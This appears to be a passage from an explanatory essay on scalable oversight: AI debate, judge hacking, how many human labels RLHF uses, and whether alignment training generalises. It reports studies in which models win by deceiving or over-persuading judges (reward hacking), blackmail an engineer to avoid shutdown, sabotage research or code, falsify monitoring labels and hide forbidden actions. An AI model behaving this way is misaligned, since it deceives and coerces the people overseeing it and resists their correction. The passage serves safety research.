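Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe two settings in which the judge needs one AI system and no critic. In the first, human answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple algebraic formula, so they are no longer a black box. Chen and colleagues present this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. In the second, a small share of wrong human answers never changes the conclusion. Chen and colleagues consider this requirement natural because people make mistakes, and suggest meeting it by rephrasing questions or taking the majority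 answer from several people. The requirement also keeps ρ low. If at least 5% of the answers must be wrong to overturn a conclusion, ρ is at most 20.

### Judges who make mistakes

When a whole decision depends on one judgment, a mistake in that judgment determines the outcome. Suppose a judge would get 1% of the million steps wrong. The judge would rarely err on a randomly chosen step, but a dishonest debater can search for one of the 10,000 steps the judge gets wrong and move the dispute there. Researchers call this judge hacking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work with a judge who is wrong about a limited set of questions.

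In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Participants chose between a true statement and a plausible false one, for example about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, assigned to argue for one of the two statements, made no significant difference.

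Debate helped, but judges were still right only 57.6% of the time, which makes them much less reliable than an oracle. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would need about 115 judges to be right 95% of the time. Mistakes aren't independent when people share a misconception, and if most people are still wrong after the debate, adding judges makes the majority verdict worse. Weighting votes by confidence in small groups raised accuracy to 65.3%. The debaters argued for fixed statements and weren't trained against these judges, so the results don't show how people would cope with a system that had learned their weaknesses.

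In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems, using the verdicts of a weaker AI model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

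The critic can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop the critic from explaining complicated flaws. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

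### Critics who miss the flaw

Cross-examination requires a critic that finds the faulty step whenever there is one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined how much a critic helps with programming problems and abstract logic puzzles. They used five pairs of AI models, and in each pair the stronger model debated and the weaker one judged. In the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its answer without opposition.

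A critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. For the other two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

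One objection produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge checks what the critic says. They regard this rule as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. It is also untested on questions about values, where a critic can't point to an input that makes the program fail.

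### Where the predictions come from

A debater can save people time by predicting their judgments only if it has already learned how they judge. In the example of the two workshops that want to divide 20 machines, the advocate proposes a split, and the critic proposes a better one if it can. Each workshop then says whether it could do its job under each proposal, so four yes-or-no answers settle the dispute.

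Nisan and Segal proved that finding the best split can take 184,756 bits of communication, and debate doesn't remove this requirement. The debaters can argue well only if they know which sets of machines suit each workshop. If those needs are as arbitrary as the proof allows, the workshops must reveal at least that many bits, either during the debate or before it. Debate moves most of this communication to an earlier stage, which may be worthwhile if the same knowledge is useful in many later debates.

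Actual preferences are far less arbitrary, but AI systems can still predict people's judgments wrongly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge debates about COVID-19, and had language models judge them while imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. The models were right 78.5% of the time and the people 70.1%, so the models didn't perfectly predict the people they imitated. A debater that relied on such predictions would sometimes expect a verdict that people don't give. The proofs for doubly-efficient debate assume accurate predictions, and it is an open problem whether approximate ones are enough.

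Even if each debate needs only one human judgment, training on a million debates takes a million judgments. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest training a model on a sample of human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. They expect this to need relatively little data because they assume judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The sample must still be large enough for the model to learn how people judge, so the lower bounds on learning from human answers apply again.

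Debate may also have a different effect on a model that replaces the human judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

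## How do the judgments used in practice compare with the bounds?

The first large experiments in training from human feedback needed surprisingly few answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip showed better behaviour. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. With 700 answers per task, simulated robots learned to move almost as well as when trained on the true score. A one-legged robot learned backflips, for which nobody had a scoring rule, from 900 answers in less than an hour. The Atari experiments used 5,500 answers per game, with mixed results.

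Training language models took more judgments. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. In 2023, Meta reported more than 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 model. The table converts these figures into bits, counting one bit for a choice between two options and log2(k!) bits for a ranking of k options.

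| System | Human judgments | Bits, ignoring errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot (2017) | 700 comparisons | 700 |
| Atari game (2017) | 5,500 comparisons | 5,500 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,000 rankings | 150,000 to 610,000 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1.4 million comparisons | 1.4 million |

These totals are tiny compared with the models they train. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, and 1.4 million bits can't set even one bit of each. Almost all the information a reward model uses to judge answers must therefore come from the text it was trained on before the comparisons.

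### Ten times fewer labels

Recent work has reduced the number of judgments further. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model with nine billion parameters in two ways. In the standard method, the original model writes all the answers, judges compare them, and then training starts. In the new method, the model is updated after every 64 comparisons, and the updated model writes the next answers. It produces 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 slightly different versions of a reward model predict which of any two a judge would prefer. The judge sees the pair on which these predictions vary most.

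For a prompt asking whether a comment is positive or negative, the least useful pair of responses to compare was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral", which give different answers, so the judge's choice shows which answer they prefer.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the new method did as well as the standard one with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons with the new method would match a billion with the standard one. That projection is much weaker evidence, because it extends the standard method's curve 5,000-fold beyond the 200,000 training prompts in the experiments. The judge was also an AI model trained on earlier human choices, with random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Real people's errors may be less regular. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing questions by a similar measure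 of disagreement made the results worse on some tasks.

### What disagreement between annotators means

Human labels contain mistakes, so each carries less than one bit. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that people gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of comparisons. By the formula for noisy answers, such a label carries between 0.53 and 0.71 bits, so 5,500 of them carry at most 2,900 to 3,900 bits.

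Video games have scores, so the researchers could tell which answers were wrong. There is usually no score for chatbot answers, so developers report how often two annotators agree. The contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That rate could imply different amounts of information per label, depending on why the contractors disagreed.

| Possible explanation of 73% agreement | Information per answer |
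|---|---|
| Everyone makes random mistakes on 16% of questions | 0.36 bits about the right answer |
| 46% of questions are clear and the rest are coin tosses | 0.46 bits if the learner knows which are clear, 0.16 if it doesn't |
| Nobody makes mistakes, but tastes differ | Up to 1 bit about that annotator's taste |

In the first row, two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. In the second, they always agree on the clear questions and half the time on the others. Asking the same person the same question twice would help to distinguish the last row from the other two, since someone with a settled taste repeats their answer. An agreement rate alone can't do this. If the first row described Llama 2's annotators, the 1.4 million comparisons would contain about 500,000 bits.

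### What a learner already knows

Prior knowledge reduces the number of answers needed. If a learner assigns probability p to the right hypothesis before asking anything, identifying that hypothesis takes about log2(1/p) bits.

Suppose exactly one of a million equally likely candidate reward functions describes what a person wants. Since log2(1,000,000) is about 19.9, the questioner needs 20 yes-or-no questions to identify it.

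Now suppose that training on human text has led the learner to divide 90% of the probability equally among 16 candidates and spread the other 10% equally over the remaining 999,984. Singling out one of the 16 then takes about 4.2 bits, and singling out one of the others takes about 23. The questioner can start by asking whether the right function is among the 16, then identify it with four more questions if it is and 20 more if it isn't. When the prior is accurate, the average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 21 = 6.6 questions, about a third of the number needed with the uniform prior.

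The worst case has risen from 20 questions to 21. A decision tree can have only a limited number of short paths, so shortening the paths to likely candidates lengthens the paths to unlikely ones. If noisy answers each provide 0.36 bits, the minimum average is about 17 answers for the concentrated prior and 55 for the uniform one.

A learner could also skip the first question and assume that the right function is one of the 16. It would then always finish in four questions, but it would be wrong for one person in ten, and for a much larger share of the people whose wishes differ from those in its training text.

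### Ten questions for one person

Personalised chatbots show how much a good prior can reduce the number of questions needed. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called UserAlign. An AI model first writes 20 answers to a user's question, or draws 40 images. The user then compares them in pairs, and UserAlign models the user's taste as a weighted sum of features, as in the earlier example of choosing a flat. Each pair consists of the current best guess and the rival that could beat it by the largest margin under any weights that fit the user's choices so far.

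Pădurean and colleagues tested this on 960 people recruited online. Half of them played a character from a short description and the other half followed their own tastes. At the end, each participant compared the selected answer with the model's default answer. For people following their own tastes, the selected answer won this often:

| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Randomly chosen comparisons | Random answer from the pool |
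|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | 5 | 79% | 73% | 44% |
| Food advice | 10 | 86% | 77% | 44% |
| Images | 10 | 80% | 78% | 42% |
| Images | 20 | 82% | 79% | 42% |

Most of the gain comes from asking any questions, even random ones. Each figure is based on about 120 sessions, so the differences between UserAlign and random comparisons are within sampling error for images and borderline for food. The differences were larger for participants who played a character (89% against 78% after ten questions about food).

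Finding someone's favourite among 20 answers takes 19 comparisons if any ranking is possible. Ten comparisons were enough here to beat the default answer most of the time, which is an easier goal. Much of the narrowing also happened before the comparisons, when the AI model reduced all possible answers to 20 plausible ones. Half of these were written for different interests that the model had generated. If none of the 20 suits the user, comparing them won't reveal an answer that would.

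UserAlign is fast partly because it treats every answer as correct. It discards all weights that contradict an answer, so a single mistake can eliminate the true ones. The version with a proof of reliability allows for noise but needs many more comparisons. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Active Preference-based Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, adjust probabilities instead of discarding weights. After each answer, they multiply the probability of the weights that fit it by 0.7 and of the others by 0.3, so later answers can make up for a mistake. They tested this on simulated users who give different weights to an assistant's harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. After ten comparisons, the estimated weights predicted the wrong choice in 2.7% of pairs when the answers were free of noise, and in 4% when about one answer in ten was wrong. Existing models had already scored every response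 for all three qualities, and the weights add up to 1, so only two numbers were left to learn.

### How long is a description of human values?

A full account of human values would be much longer than a description of someone's taste in food or pictures. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates its length at between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. The low estimate is based on how much zookeepers and parents have to read to look after animals and children well. The high estimate is the size of a library with a hundred illustrated textbooks on each of a hundred subjects.

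Even the low figure is 800 million bits, more than 500 times what Llama 2's comparisons could contain. But most of that information is already in books, which language models are trained on. The post suggests that developers could supply much of the rest as a list of trusted sources, with a way to connect them to the system's own concepts. The number of bits people still have to provide is the description length relative to what the model has already learned, which may be very small. The instruction "do what a thoughtful, kind doctor would do" takes fewer than 400 bits to type, and it specifies a detailed pattern of behaviour only because the model has learned so much about doctors.

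The post argues that a learner that is 99.9% right about how to care for people has probably made its mistakes in the less important details. It is replying to the common objection that values are fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, illustrates that objection by pointing out that dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar to your friend. The post replies that knowledge about caring for people is different, because medicine and parenting have a small core of essentials, such as not treating colds with strychnine, and many details that matter less.

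That reply seems reasonable for random mistakes. The post makes an exception for adversarial situations, in which an intelligent opponent looks for the errors. Training a system to maximise a learned score can create such a situation without anyone intending it, because the training rewards the system for finding errors in the score.

### Where nobody asks

A prior can also assign high probability to the wrong preferences in situations that the questions never cover. Suppose two of the 16 likely reward functions agree about every ordinary request and differ only on what an AI system should do when it is about to be shut down. If the prior favours the wrong one by ten to one, a million answers about ordinary requests will not change those odds.

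Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe something close to this at Anthropic. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the training meant to make them helpful and harmless had consisted of chats, but in the tests they acted on their own and used software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that where this training had gaps, the models fell back on what they had learned from human text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. In support of this, the models misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

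Christiano and colleagues found a simpler version of this problem in 2017. When they collected all the answers at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true score. In the tennis-like game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. Collecting answers throughout training prevented this, because people could judge new behaviour as it appeared.

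### Labels written by AI

Developers fill such gaps without asking people more questions by letting AI models write or judge the training examples according to written principles. A 20,000-word set of principles contains roughly 120,000 bits from people, at the usual estimate of about one bit per character of English. An AI model can turn those principles into millions of judgments, but the judgments contain no information about people beyond what was already in the principles, the instructions and the model's earlier training. The simulated judge in Asghari and colleagues' experiments has the same limit, since its choices contain only information from the human answers behind it and from its text training, however many choices it makes.

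AI-written examples can still help a great deal, because models in practice don't learn everything that could be inferred from the available information. Kutasov and colleagues had a Claude model write conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. In the last step, the model rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Adding that step reduced misbehavior in models trained on the conversations from 19% of test cases to about 1%, even though people had supplied the same constitution both times.

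AI judges can spread their mistakes. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used a preference model (a reward model from their usual training) to pick the best examples of how to behave in the dilemmas. This worked worse than removing the examples in which the AI misbehaved. They suspect that the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations. If so, more labels from it would have had the same fault.

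### Does the training carry over?

Whether people can skip questions about most situations depends on how well training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues compared several sets of training examples on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The figures are averages over three tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

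| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI also explaining its values | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma | About 1% |

The last row is the most interesting, because giving advice in a chat is very different from acting alone with software tools. That training also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests had little effect outside them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received it. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced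 blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the constitution also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar idea. Training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic chats and tasks, whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made little difference. OpenAI describes its negative results as preliminary. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that success depends on details nobody yet understands well.

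Anthropic was also more cautious in later reports. In July 2026, its *Alignment Science Blog* presented case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The gains in *Teaching Claude Why* were real, but they are best read as evidence that some training carries over to some new situations.

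### Familiar inputs and the hardest case

None of these successes conflicts with a worst-case lower bound, because the tests may not have included the hardest cases. If a system passes all 1,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of situations of the same kind, but that still allows up to three million failures in a billion conversations. The tests provide very little evidence about situations of a different kind. Kutasov and colleagues express the same reservation about Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on their tests of misbehaviour.

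Experiments can show that a bound's assumptions don't fit the people tested. If an AI system found the best way to divide 20 machines between each of a thousand pairs of workshops after ten questions per pair, that would be strong evidence that workshops' needs are rarely arbitrary. The lower bound for workshops with arbitrary needs would still hold. The system might be unable to recognize such a pair, because a prior that makes ten questions enough for ordinary workshops also leads the system to answer confidently for unusual ones.
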